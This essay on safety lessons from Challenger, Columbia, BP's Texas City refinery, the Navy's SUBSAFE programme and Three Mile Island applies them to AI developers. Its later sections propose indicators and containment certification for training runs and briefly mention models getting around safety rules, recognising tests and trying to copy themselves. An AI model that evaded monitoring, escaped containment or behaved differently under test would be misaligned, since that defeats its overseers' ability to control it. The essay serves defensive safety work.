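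Her account gives two other reasons why nobody interrupted this. The first is what she calls a culture of production. NASA's funding depended on keeping to a schedule, so it halted flights for plainly deadly faults and kept flying with ambiguous ones. The second is structural secrecy. Senior officials knew about the faults, but they relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious the faults were. Nobody needed to hide anything, because people followed the procedures and so felt sure they had done everything possible for safety.

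The O-ring evidence supports her account of the years before the launch. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed briefing on every known case of erosion. The briefing concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and headquarters agreed. The Commission thought the history in that briefing was enough to require a repair before the next flight. More reporting would therefore not have helped much if officials received the project's interpretation along with the facts.

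Her account fits the last six months before the accident less well. Marshall broke a written rule by not telling Johnson about the bar on launches, and the warnings from Boisjoly and Ebeling show that some people no longer accepted the problem as others did. Headquarters never learned that cold was a concern. On these points the Commission seems right to complain that managers kept problems to themselves, and normalisation explains only why they thought they didn't need to report them.

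The two explanations differ on what would happen if NASA replaced the managers and rewrote the procedures. NASA did both after 1986, and seventeen years later different people made much the same mistake. This is the best evidence for Vaughan's view. The Columbia investigators also adopted her view, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it might be because she worked on the investigation as a researcher and writer. Hindsight is also a problem. The people who approved flights with eroded seals had also approved flights with many other anomalies that never hurt anyone, and neither inquiry produced a test that would have identified the fatal ones in advance.

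### Why the reforms did not last

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint and took 32 months to return to flight. It moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters, put astronauts into management, let working engineers attend the whole series of flight reviews, and built databases to track anomalies. The Commission had also asked for a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA created the office without that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and got their funding from the activities they were checking.

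The shuttle programme then lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in about a decade, according to the Columbia investigators. NASA cut its safety staff and passed more of the work to contractors, on the theory that the contractors would manage safety themselves. At least one person held three safety posts. Staff also worked evenings and weekends to meet a February 2004 deadline for delivering part of the International Space Station. Vaughan points out that the Commission had told NASA to match its launches to its resources, although the White House and Congress set those resources. The Commission had treated the pressure as NASA's own doing, and nobody outside NASA had to change anything.

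The shuttle flew 87 successful missions between the two accidents, which made NASA more willing to accept warning signs. The reforms made after Challenger also added to people's confidence, because they assumed that so many boards and procedures must be catching the dangerous problems. Everyone responsible signed off on each review, so in practice nobody was accountable for the result.

The Columbia investigators doubted that renewed vigilance would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, so they recommended taking certain decisions away from the shuttle programme. NASA should set up an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them", according to the text published by Spaceflight Now. A separate safety organisation would have authority over safety staff at every level. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins,"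 Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, said in a report by Graham Warwick for FlightGlobal. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could still have imposed his bar on launches, but he would have needed the agreement of someone not responsible for delivering launches before he could lift it.

Independence alone would not have been enough. Before Columbia, NASA already had an outside safety panel with no stake in the shuttle's schedule. According to Vaughan, it visited too seldom and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers had already judged serious. NASA's internal safety staff were there every day but could not run their own tests. An authority that has to judge a waiver from the project's own analysis is in much the same position as headquarters was in August 1985. To do better, it needs its own engineers and enough money to run tests, such as firing foam at a wing, before anyone has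 proved that they are necessary.

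## The Texas City refinery: a good injury record and a failing plant

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured about 180. NASA's managers had seen the damage to the shuttles and come to regard it as normal, whereas BP's senior managers mostly watched the rate of injuries to workers, which had little to do with the danger of an explosion. The refinery had made over $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other BP refinery. Six days before the explosion, its head told the plant's supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever", and judged by the injury rate, he may well have been right.

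### How the tower overfilled

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated the accident for two years and modelled its inquiry on the Columbia investigation. The accident happened as operators restarted part of a petrol-making unit after a month of maintenance. They were filling a 170-foot (52 m) tower that separated a flammable liquid into lighter and heavier parts. A furnace heated the liquid, light vapour left at the top, and heavy liquid drained from the bottom through a valve. The operators' gauge measured the liquid level only within a five-foot span in the bottom nine feet of the tower.

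The night crew began filling the tower at 2.15 a.m. One high-level alarm sounded at 3.09 and stayed on throughout the incident, but a second, set a few inches higher, never sounded. The lead operator stopped filling when the gauge read 99 per cent, or just under nine feet, but the liquid was about 13 feet deep. The written procedure called for 50 per cent, but operators usually went higher because the level tended to drop during a start-up, and running out of liquid could damage the furnace. The lead operator went home an hour early, and the day shift found one line in the log: "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with."

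That morning the shift managers left a meeting understanding that the tower would not start, because the storage tanks seemed to be full, but nobody told the crew. The crew then misunderstood one another about where the tower's products should go, and the operator at the controls closed the valve that drained the tower. At 9.51 the crew began pumping in more liquid, at about 20,000 barrels a day, and soon lit the furnace. The one supervisor who knew the unit left at 10.47 for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him.

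| Time | Level on the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11.16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11.50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12.42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1.04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The reading fell as the tower filled because the gauge worked by buoyancy. Once liquid covered the gauge completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density, which dropped as the furnace warmed the liquid. The operator expected the level to fall as the tower heated up, so the falling reading didn't seem wrong.

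Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. Three hours of pumping at that rate would add 105,000 gallons, enough to fill two-thirds of the tower, and almost nothing had come out. But the control screens did not clearly show the imbalance, and BP had not trained its operators to calculate it.

When the pressure rose at about 12.40, the crew turned down the furnace and opened the drain valve. But the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the liquid coming in, so the tower's contents expanded. At 1.14 they spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the side. The weight of liquid in the pipe forced open three relief valves, and about 52,000 gallons poured through them in six minutes.

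The valves emptied into a drum with a tall stack open to the air, a design from the 1950s. A safer system would have sent the release to a flare, which burns off flammable gas. The drum filled up, its alarm failed, and liquid shot out of the stack. An idling diesel pickup probably ignited the vapour. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. BP's pre-start-up review required someone to confirm that such workers had left the area, but nobody carried out the review because the coordinator responsible did not know that it applied.

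### Warnings, repairs and budgets

Operators had reported the faulty gauge before the start-up, but supervisors decided there was no time to repair it. A glass panel for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for years. The day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop testing the alarms because the unit was starting up, then initialled the form to record the tests as complete.

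In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, cited a similar vent drum at the refinery as unsafe but withdrew the citation in a settlement. The refinery's previous owner, Amoco, replaced the drum in 1997 with another of the same kind. BP's engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but managers chose a cheaper option.

Between 1994 and 2004 the drum was involved in eight serious incidents. Two led to fires, and six released vapour clouds at or near ground level that could have exploded. The investigators' report gives inconsistent figures for how many BP or Amoco investigated: none in its summary, three in one chapter, and two "as safety incidents" in another. On any of these counts, the company did not investigate most of the incidents and so learned nothing from them. In the first incident, in February 1994, operators overfilled a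 different tower in the same unit while its gauge was stuck at 91 per cent.

High liquid levels had also become routine in the tower that overflowed in 2005. In more than three-quarters of its 19 start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid rose above the gauge's range. BP had a computer system for reporting when equipment went outside its safe limits, but nobody had set an upper limit for this tower's level or switched on the reporting feature.

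The operator at the controls had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night. The investigators estimated that he had lost 43.5 hours of sleep in total. They thought fatigue had probably led the crew to focus on relieving the pressure without asking why it kept rising. This explanation is a reconstruction, and a rested crew with the same gauge might also have missed the cause. The operator was also running three units alone, although earlier staffing reviews had recommended a second operator for start-ups.

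BP merged two control-room jobs into one in 1999, when its London headquarters called for a 25 per cent cut in fixed costs. Between 1998 and 2004, the training department that served Texas City and neighbouring BP plants lost half its budget, and its staff fell from 28 to 8. Headquarters asked for another 25 per cent cut for 2005, and the refinery's head got less than half of it restored.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed deficiencies "at all levels of the BP Corporation" when it announced its findings, and its report listed cost-cutting among the causes. A separate panel commissioned by BP did not have enough information to conclude that BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. The two findings are compatible, because budget cuts can weaken safeguards unintentionally. Maintenance spending at Texas City rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid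 for breakdowns.

### What the injury rate left out

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, James Baker, examined BP's five American refineries. It found that BP had taken falling injury rates as evidence that its process safety was acceptable. BP had become fairly good at preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, in which the worker at risk is usually close to the hazard and can do something about it. Explosions depend on valves, alarms, pipe walls and procedures that the people injured may know nothing about. Explosions are also so rare that in an ordinary year they add nothing to the injury rate.

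In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. Four months earlier a pipe had burst and caused a $30 million fire, and in May a contractor had fallen to his death. BP's rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. Two more workers died in September, scalded by water and steam. A BP vice-president later said executives had considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

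Other people at BP had reached the opposite conclusion. A survey of more than a thousand workers, completed in January 2005, found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and some thought their managers worried too much about seat belts. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

BP also had better figures than the injury rate, including its count of losses of containment, which are leaks from pipes and vessels. At Texas City these rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. If leaks happened independently and at a steady rate, the 2002 and 2004 totals would typically differ by about √(399 + 607) ≈ 32, but they differed by 208. Chance therefore can't explain the rise, though better reporting could explain part of it. The panel concluded that BP either did not understand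 or did not accept what its leak and inspection figures meant. Staff combined the figures from different refineries as they passed them up the company, which made a bad trend at any one refinery harder to see.

After three accidents at BP's complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, the British regulator had already criticised the company's reliance on injury rates, and BP had acknowledged that they could create "a false sense of security". The panel did not think BP was unusual in relying on them. American law required companies to record injuries but did not require an equivalent figure for process safety, and OSHA concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates.

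### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators record failures after they happen, such as injuries, leaks, fires and alarms that failed when operators needed them. Leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, unfinished repairs and missed training, are measured before any accident. BP erred partly by relying on lagging indicators and partly by choosing one for the wrong hazard. Leaks would have been a far more informative lagging indicator than injuries.

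By the time the panel reported, BP's headquarters was tracking six measures of process safety:

| Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|
| Overdue inspections and tests | Uncontrolled releases |
| Completed assessments of major accident risk | Major accidents caused by equipment failure |
| Completed recommendations from those assessments | Equipment failures that could have caused a major accident |

The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, wrote *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) for companies that already have a safety system and need to check whether it works. The regulator recommends using both kinds of indicator, which it calls "dual assurance". For a high-level alarm, a company might record the share of tests done on time and the number of times the alarm failed to sound. If tests are on schedule but the alarm keeps failing, the tests are probably poor. A company that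 tracked only one figure would miss this.

A count of overdue inspections needs a careful definition. Texas City reported 1,788 at the end of 2004 and 133 a year later. But BP's refineries used different units: some counted whole piping systems, each with hundreds or thousands of measuring points, while others counted each point. The Cherry Point refinery in Washington State reported almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's consultants found several vessels and numerous pipes there overdue for inspection.

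### What a clean record can show

Companies with dangerous operations often cite a long period without an accident as evidence of safety. A standard calculation shows how much such a record can support. Suppose each trial fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

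(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a crew before Challenger's last flight. At this level of confidence, that record ruled out only failure rates above about 12 per cent, or one flight in eight. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a failure to support its managers' estimated failure rate of 1 in 100,000. At Texas City, 19 start-ups of the tower without an explosion put an upper bound of about 15 per cent on the chance of an explosion per start-up.

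An AI developer that had completed 1,000 training runs without a serious incident could put the bound at about 0.3 per cent a run. If the true rate were that high, the next 1,000 runs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one serious incident. The true rate might be much lower, but the clean record can't show that.

These figures hold only if the developer notices every failure and the runs are independent. If its monitoring catches only half of the serious incidents, the bound doubles to 0.6 per cent. A thousand runs that use the same software and monitoring system may all share a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions, so they provide less evidence than a thousand independent runs would.

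The most troublesome assumption is that the failure rate stays the same. At a refinery it can rise gradually as pipes corrode and experienced people leave. An AI developer changes the system deliberately, because each new model is meant to do things the last one couldn't. If only 20 of the 1,000 clean runs involved the current model, and the earlier models were too weak to cause the incident, then *n* is 20 and the bound is about 14 per cent. For a model that has not run yet, *n* is zero and the formula gives no bound. Earlier runs may still be useful evidence, but someone has to argue that the new model resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. The developer most needs that argument after a large jump in capability, when it is least convincing.

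### Indicators for an AI developer

The table pairs some of the refinery measures with possible equivalents for an AI developer. BP had adopted the first two measures by the time the panel reported and was considering the other three at Texas City. The AI equivalents are all proposals drawn by analogy.

| Refinery measure | Status at BP | Proposed equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue inspections and tests | In use | Tests of monitoring and shutdown systems that are past their due date |
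| Completed recommendations from risk assessments | In use | Known faults in safeguards that staff have not fixed by the deadline |
| Compliance with rules on critical alarms | Under consideration | Share of monitoring alerts that staff close without investigating |
| Temporary repairs | Under consideration | Exceptions to safety rules, with the age of each and the number of renewals |
| Overdue reviews of changes | Under consideration | Changes to models or their permissions that took effect before anyone reviewed their safety |

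The number of renewals matters because one exception may be reasonable when a long series is not. At NASA, a running count would have drawn attention to the six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last flight. Each measure also needs a limit, set in advance, at which a named person has to act or stop the work. BP's leak figures rose for three years, but no such limit required anyone to respond.

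The usual objection is that people will manipulate any number their managers watch, and there is plenty of evidence of this at Texas City. The person responsible for operators' appraisals recorded them all as done, but an audit found that only 25 per cent of the unit's operators received one each year. According to its records, the unit had a programme of emergency drills, but auditors found no sign of it. The 2005 safety plan noted that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. An AI developer would face the same problem, since an engineer can close an alert in seconds and mark it "investigated" without looking into it.

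Taking the measures out of people's pay is an obvious remedy, but it has a drawback. After BP removed the completion of process-safety tasks from its bonus formula in 2003, the completion rate fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. The figures don't show whether people had been doing more of the work because BP paid them for it or had been better at making it look finished.

Completed tasks don't guarantee safety, even when the records are honest. AIHA (2025), an association for workplace health specialists, reports that 25 of the investigators' 26 recommendations had been successfully closed by the accident's twentieth anniversary. Yet the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects Texas City with a later fatal fire at the refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five refineries that the Baker panel had examined.

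The better reply to the objection is that outsiders can check a leading indicator against the thing it describes. Auditors exposed the false appraisal figures by looking at the records themselves, and the panel's consultants did the same with Cherry Point's inspections. An AI developer could have people outside the monitoring team reopen a random sample of closed alerts. The zero-failure formula works well here because the alerts already exist and don't change while the reviewers examine them. If the reviewers reopen a random 59 alerts from a large pool and find that staff properly investigated every one, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all closed alerts were closed improperly.

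## SUBSAFE: how the US Navy made submarine safety a matter of evidence

The submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Within two months the US Navy had created SUBSAFE, a safety programme for submarines, and in the next forty years it lost no submarine certified under the programme. Under SUBSAFE, a submarine may not operate freely until the Navy holds evidence that it can keep water out and get back to the surface. Before Challenger's last launch, by contrast, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

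### The loss of Thresher

Thresher was the first of a new class and could reportedly dive to 1,300 feet (about 400 m), nearly twice the limit of earlier post-war American submarines. It had just spent nine months at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard for repairs and changes. The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) gives the court's best reconstruction of the accident. Water entered the engine room through an opening two to five inches wide, and an electrical fault then shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without its main propulsion. The crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but the air system was weak and prone to freezing. Until then the Navy had tested such systems only for a few seconds at shallow depth, according to a 2021 analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute.

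The court listed a faulty pipe joint first among the possible causes of the leak. Thresher had more than 3,000 joints sealed with melted silver alloy in pipes where a failure would be dangerous. Six submarines, including Thresher, had already had serious failures of such joints. In August 1962 the Bureau of Ships, the Navy's shipbuilding office, ordered the yard to keep at least one team testing the old joints with ultrasound throughout the overhaul. The yard treated this as a job that must not delay the ship. By 29 November the team had tested 145 joints and rejected 13.8 per cent of them. To test many more, workers would have had to strip insulation off the pipes, and on 4 December the yard's managers decided against it. They told Thresher's captain, but not the Bureau or any of the captain's superiors.

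The team started with the joints that had no insulation, so the 145 it tested were not a random sample. If they had been, the result would imply roughly 250 to 580 bad joints among 3,000, but the true number could lie outside that range. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, said that possibly more than 400 joints were bad. Sullivan, the Navy's authority on SUBSAFE's technical requirements, was testifying to Congress in the months after the loss of Columbia.

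Many senior officers, including the yard's commander, trusted the old joints because they had survived more than 40 dives to full depth and a series of deliberate underwater explosions. NASA's managers reasoned similarly about the O-rings. Forty dives without a disaster show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a disaster on the next dive is below about 7 per cent. Even that assumes nothing has changed, and Thresher had since gone through nine months of work. In March 1963, people at the yard were still finding damage from the explosions.

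The tests had been slow partly because of record-keeping. The same yard had tested about twice as many joints on another submarine, Skipjack, and more than a fifth had failed. Captain John Guerry, an officer at the yard, told the court that the Skipjack team had not recorded which joint was which. That method was quicker but left no usable evidence. On Thresher the team had to identify each joint, and Guerry admitted that his people had "let paperwork bog them down". The yard gave up the slower method after 145 joints.

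The court found that Portsmouth sometimes used specifications "as goals rather than requirements", and that no organisation in the Navy was responsible solely for submarine safety. Yet by the usual signs the yard had been getting better. In two years it had raised its quality-assurance staff from 152 to 243 and more than doubled its spending on the programme, and its people thought Thresher was the best thing they had built. The Navy's shipbuilding was also growing too fast for its engineers. In four years the annual programme had gone from about $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion, while the limit on the Bureau's civilian staff in Washington fell from 3,800 to 3,100. The court blamed the pace of the work and of technical change rather than any individual.

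Researchers still disagree about the leak. A volunteer team whose findings appeared in a 2023 USNI article thinks major flooding is unlikely, partly because the crew of a nearby rescue ship heard air blowing and the hull collapsing but no water rushing in. The team thinks smaller leaks had probably made Thresher too heavy, and that the underlying mistake was to send a submarine so deep with systems and procedures carried over from submarines that didn't dive as deep. Either way, Thresher took on water and could not recover, and SUBSAFE addresses both problems.

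### What the Navy requires

SUBSAFE is deliberately limited to making sure that a submarine stays watertight and can recover if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers use diagrams to mark every structure, system and component that matters for those two functions, and the rules apply to everything inside that boundary. Workers have a duty to know whether their job falls inside it.

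Certification covers design, material, fabrication and testing. A submarine needs one approval before its sea trials and another before unrestricted operations, and both depend on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which compares the methods of several dangerous industries, defines this as any verifiable statement of fact about quality, in numbers or words, based on observations, measurements or tests. A weld record or pressure-test form counts, but a skilled welder's assurance does not. Without such a record, the Navy has no basis for certifying the work, however good it is.

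Estimates of probability don't count towards certification either, because nobody can verify them. Under that rule, the NASA managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 would not have counted towards clearing the shuttle to fly.

A certificate would soon be worthless if people could open and reclose a certified system without telling anyone, so the Navy uses a procedure called re-entry control. Before work starts, someone has to identify the job and the standards it must meet. The people who authorise, carry out and test the work each sign for their part, and their records have to show that the system is fully back to standard. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical equipment at fixed intervals, and headquarters tracks any inspections they miss.

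Auditors examine a sample of the records and the installed equipment on every new or overhauled submarine. They also visit each organisation that does SUBSAFE work, including contractors and the Navy's headquarters, to judge whether its procedures can produce work fit to certify.

Staff attend compulsory annual training based on the loss of Thresher. They watch a video about the accident and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. Few of the staff can have known anyone aboard Thresher, and without a reminder like this they could easily mistake the signatures for bureaucracy.

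Three offices at the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which is responsible for building and maintaining the Navy's ships, divide the authority between them:

| Office | What it controls | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Cost, schedule and delivery; gathers the evidence for certification | Setting or waiving technical requirements |
| Technical authority | Technical standards, and any permission to depart from them | Cost and schedule |
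| Safety and quality assurance office | The running of SUBSAFE, and audits of everyone who works under it | Technical standards and delivery |

The programme manager, the technical authority and the safety office can each stop a certification until the problem is resolved. A programme manager who is running late must get any waiver from the technical authority, whose own schedule does not benefit from granting it. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA to have a similar technical authority. The Navy's separation of these roles is incomplete, because the safety office belongs to the directorate whose head signs the certificates for overhauled submarines.

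### One pipe joint, from purchase to certificate

Suppose a shipyard is installing a seawater pipe that is an inch and a half wide and has a silver-brazed joint. The steps below follow Sullivan's account, with some details from the recommendations of the U.S. Navy's court of inquiry.

1. *Design.* Engineers mark the pipe as inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and the technical authority sets the standard for the joint. The court wanted welded joints in new submarines for pipes of more than two inches, but this one is small enough to braze.
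2. *Material.* The purchase contract states the requirements. Staff inspect the metal when it arrives and control its storage and handling, so that the brazer gets the right alloy.
3. *Worker.* NAVSEA requires both the brazer and the brazing procedure to pass tests before any production work. A brazer who then goes more than about six months without using the process no longer has an active qualification under NAVSEA's rules.
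4. *Fabrication.* The brazer makes the joint and signs a record certifying that it meets the requirements.
5. *Testing.* A technician measures the bond with ultrasound. In 1962 the alloy had to have bonded at least 40 per cent of the surface. The court also wanted inspectors to record the defects that brazers could fix on the spot. Portsmouth's inspectors had left those out, so managers never saw how often the process went wrong.
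6. *Review.* Someone independent of the work checks the records, and auditors may include the joint in their sample.
7. *Certificate.* The programme manager presents the complete package to a senior official, with the technical authority and the safety office in the room. The official has to confirm that they agree and deal with any dissent. After the sea trials there is a second review.
8. *Afterwards.* The Navy keeps the records for as long as it keeps the submarine. If a mechanic disturbs the joint ten years later, re-entry control applies and the joint needs new evidence.

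In December 1962 the managers at Portsmouth could leave most of Thresher's old joints untested because the submarine could sail without the tests. Under SUBSAFE, to do that they would have needed a formal waiver from a technical authority who had no stake in the yard's deadline.

### How much the programme achieved

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Between the start of SUBSAFE and Sullivan's testimony in October 2003 it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not certified under SUBSAFE, but Sullivan said it sank for reasons the programme would not have addressed, so its loss is not evidence that certification works.

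At the old rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 losses in those forty years, and the chance of one or none would have been roughly 1 in 40,000. Luck can't explain the change, but something other than SUBSAFE might. The old average covers two world wars and several generations of submarine, and the rate may already have been falling. If it had fallen to one loss every ten years by 1963, the chance of one or none in the next forty years would be about 9 per cent.

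The submarines also improved. After Thresher, the Navy installed a new emergency system that sent compressed air to the ballast tanks by a shorter, clearer path. The Navy also let crews on all its nuclear submarines use the heat left in a reactor after a shutdown to drive to the surface. These changes may have prevented more deaths than the record-keeping did.

The two are hard to separate, though, because the Navy used lessons from the inquiry to write SUBSAFE's requirements, and the evidence shows whether a particular submarine meets them. When the court had the ballast system tested on one of Thresher's sister ships, ice formed on strainers in the air lines and blocked the flow. According to USNI, those strainers were not part of the system's design. Checking the actual pipes against the drawing might have led to their removal, which a better drawing would not have done. The ballast system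 was also too weak as designed, and the records would not have helped with that flaw because they would have shown that the yard had built the system to plan.

The Navy set up the independent safety office only in September 1985, during a review of the whole programme, so the office cannot explain the first 22 years of the record. Its audits soon found discrepancies. SUBSAFE components had also begun to fail in ways that raised doubts about the quality of the work. A group of senior experts, whose work became more urgent after the Challenger accident, found complacency "fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals, and the court had said almost exactly the same about Portsmouth in 1963. This episode is in some ways better evidence for SUBSAFE than the count of losses, because the Navy discovered the decline and acted on it before another submarine sank.

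Most of this account comes from Sullivan, who had good reason to present the programme well. NASA sent a team to study SUBSAFE and came to a similar view in a report completed six weeks before the space shuttle Columbia broke up (NASA, 2002). The team found clear requirements, few waivers, and compliance checks that did not depend on the programme managers. The Navy reviewed the report for accuracy, so it is not fully independent either.

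Sullivan did not say how much SUBSAFE cost, but the testing on Thresher shows roughly how long such work can take. Three months after the Bureau's order, one team had tested 145 old joints. At that pace, the team would have needed about five years to test all 3,000. The programme also depends on experienced engineers, who are hard to keep. NAVSEA hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998 but gained only 300 overall, and Sullivan told Congress he was worried about whether it could keep overseeing submarine work properly.

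### What could count as evidence for a training run

The Navy's evidence is useful because engineers understand how pipes fail. They know roughly how a joint's measured bond relates to the pressure it will withstand, so they can use the measurement to judge the danger. AI developers have no comparable theory. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* points out that an AI system has no components that engineers can evaluate separately, and that nobody can draw up a complete and stable list of the accidents it might cause. Models can also find ways around safety rules, and developers cannot directly test for dangers like a catastrophic loss of control. The paper concludes that nobody can currently verify that an AI system is safe the way engineers can verify that a hull is.

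If the Navy's rule were applied strictly to the claim that a new model is safe, it would therefore stop every frontier training run. Some people would welcome that. The paper argues for requiring proofs of safety against the most serious risks, and for urgent research to make such proofs possible.

Under SUBSAFE, the Navy certifies only that a submarine is watertight and can recover from flooding, not that it is safe in every respect. An AI developer could take a similarly limited approach and certify that a model in training can reach the outside world only through approved routes, and that staff can stop the run and regain control. Both assurances depend largely on ordinary computers and networks, which engineers understand much better than they understand the model.

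If a developer had a rule that its training machines have no connection to the internet, the evidence would include the approved network settings, a record that the machines are using them, and the results of tests in which people who do not work on the model try to connect from inside. If an engineer later had to download some software, she would open a connection under something like re-entry control, and the certificate would lapse until someone had closed the connection and repeated the tests. Staff would show that they can stop a training run by halting a real one without warning and recording how long it took.

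Evidence about the model's behaviour is harder to use. Someone can verify that the model did not try to copy itself in 500 trials, but this supports a conclusion about safety only if the model would behave the same way outside the trials. A capable model might recognise a test. A safety case would have to argue openly for the assumption that behaviour stays the same, because no measurement establishes it. Submarine engineers similarly use probability estimates to improve the design against hazards with no history, such as lithium-ion battery fires, but core certification still depends on facts that someone can check.

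Containment tests can also mislead if they are easier than the real conditions. The Navy had tested its ballast systems for a few seconds in shallow water. A developer that tests its network barriers against last year's model would make the same mistake. A certificate should therefore state the level of capability it covers, much as a submarine has a maximum depth. If the model exceeded that level during the run, staff would pause until they had new evidence. Unlike a submarine's depth, which the captain controls, a model's capability can rise further than anyone expected while the run continues.

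Software can also produce thousands of dated and signed records that nobody has read. *Unsafe at any AUC* lists symbolic compliance and easily gamed standards among the hazards that organisations create for themselves. SUBSAFE's auditors inspect the installed equipment as well as its paperwork. Similarly, an auditor of a training run would have to test the controls by attempting the forbidden connection and ordering the run to stop.

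## Three Mile Island and the two standards of nuclear power: adequate protection and excellence

American law requires nuclear power stations to give the public "adequate protection", whatever that costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, enforces this minimum. The power companies also run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every plant and presses its managers to go well beyond the minimum, towards what it calls excellence. They founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A very similar fault had occurred in Ohio eighteen months before the accident, but the engineers who understood the danger never got a warning to the plants.

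### The warning from Ohio

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Pressure rose in the cooling system, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed after a few seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve was shut because a light in the control room showed only whether it had received the signal to close. They also read a gauge as showing that the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency pumps, which were supplying water that the reactor needed. About half the core melted, although very little radiation escaped.

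A similar accident had begun on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open there too, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps for the same reason. But the reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of full power, and after about twenty minutes the operators noticed the open valve and stopped the leak before the core was damaged.

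Two of the manufacturer's engineers, Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn, worried about what operators would do if this happened again. On 1 November Kelly wrote a memo about giving customers guidance on the emergency pumps. The Kemeny Commission, which President Jimmy Carter appointed to investigate Three Mile Island, later collected the correspondence that followed. Kelly's colleague J. F. Walters replied that the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly, given their training. Dunn wrote twice to Jim Taylor, and another memo went to B. A. Karrasch, but almost seventeen months after Kelly's first memo, no guidance had reached the plants. According to the NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, newspapers were reporting by July 1979 that the company's analyses might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, or made it much less serious, if operators had received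 them in time.

People passed the question to colleagues who had other work to do, and nobody had the job of making sure the operators got an answer.

### People before equipment

The commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the main problems were with people, not equipment. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the stuck valve would have caused only a minor incident. But the commission did not put most of the blame on the operators. It also criticised the company that trained them, the manufacturer that did not warn them and the regulator that approved the arrangements.

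MIT Technology Review quotes Kemeny's account of asking a witness who ran training for a manufacturer to name the most important improvement he had made. The witness said he had barred engineers from teaching operators, because engineers "can't talk so that people can understand them". He may have been right that engineers lectured poorly, but his rule separated operators, who would have to deal with a reactor failure, from the people who knew how one could happen.

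The commission also thought that the industry's long record without public harm had turned its belief in its own safety into a conviction, and that companies had come to equate regulatory compliance with safety. It therefore asked the government to set strict standards and the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That wording appears in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the federal Oil Spill Commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. The chapter studied nuclear power as a possible model for offshore drilling.

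### A legal minimum, whatever it costs

The Atomic Energy Act does not define "adequate protection", and for years companies and campaigners disagreed about whether the NRC could consider cost when deciding what was adequate. The dispute came to court over backfitting, the practice of ordering changes to a plant that already has its licence. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that it would order a change only if it substantially improved safety and the improvement justified the cost. The rule exempted changes needed to avoid "undue risk", the NRC's other name for the adequate-protection standard.

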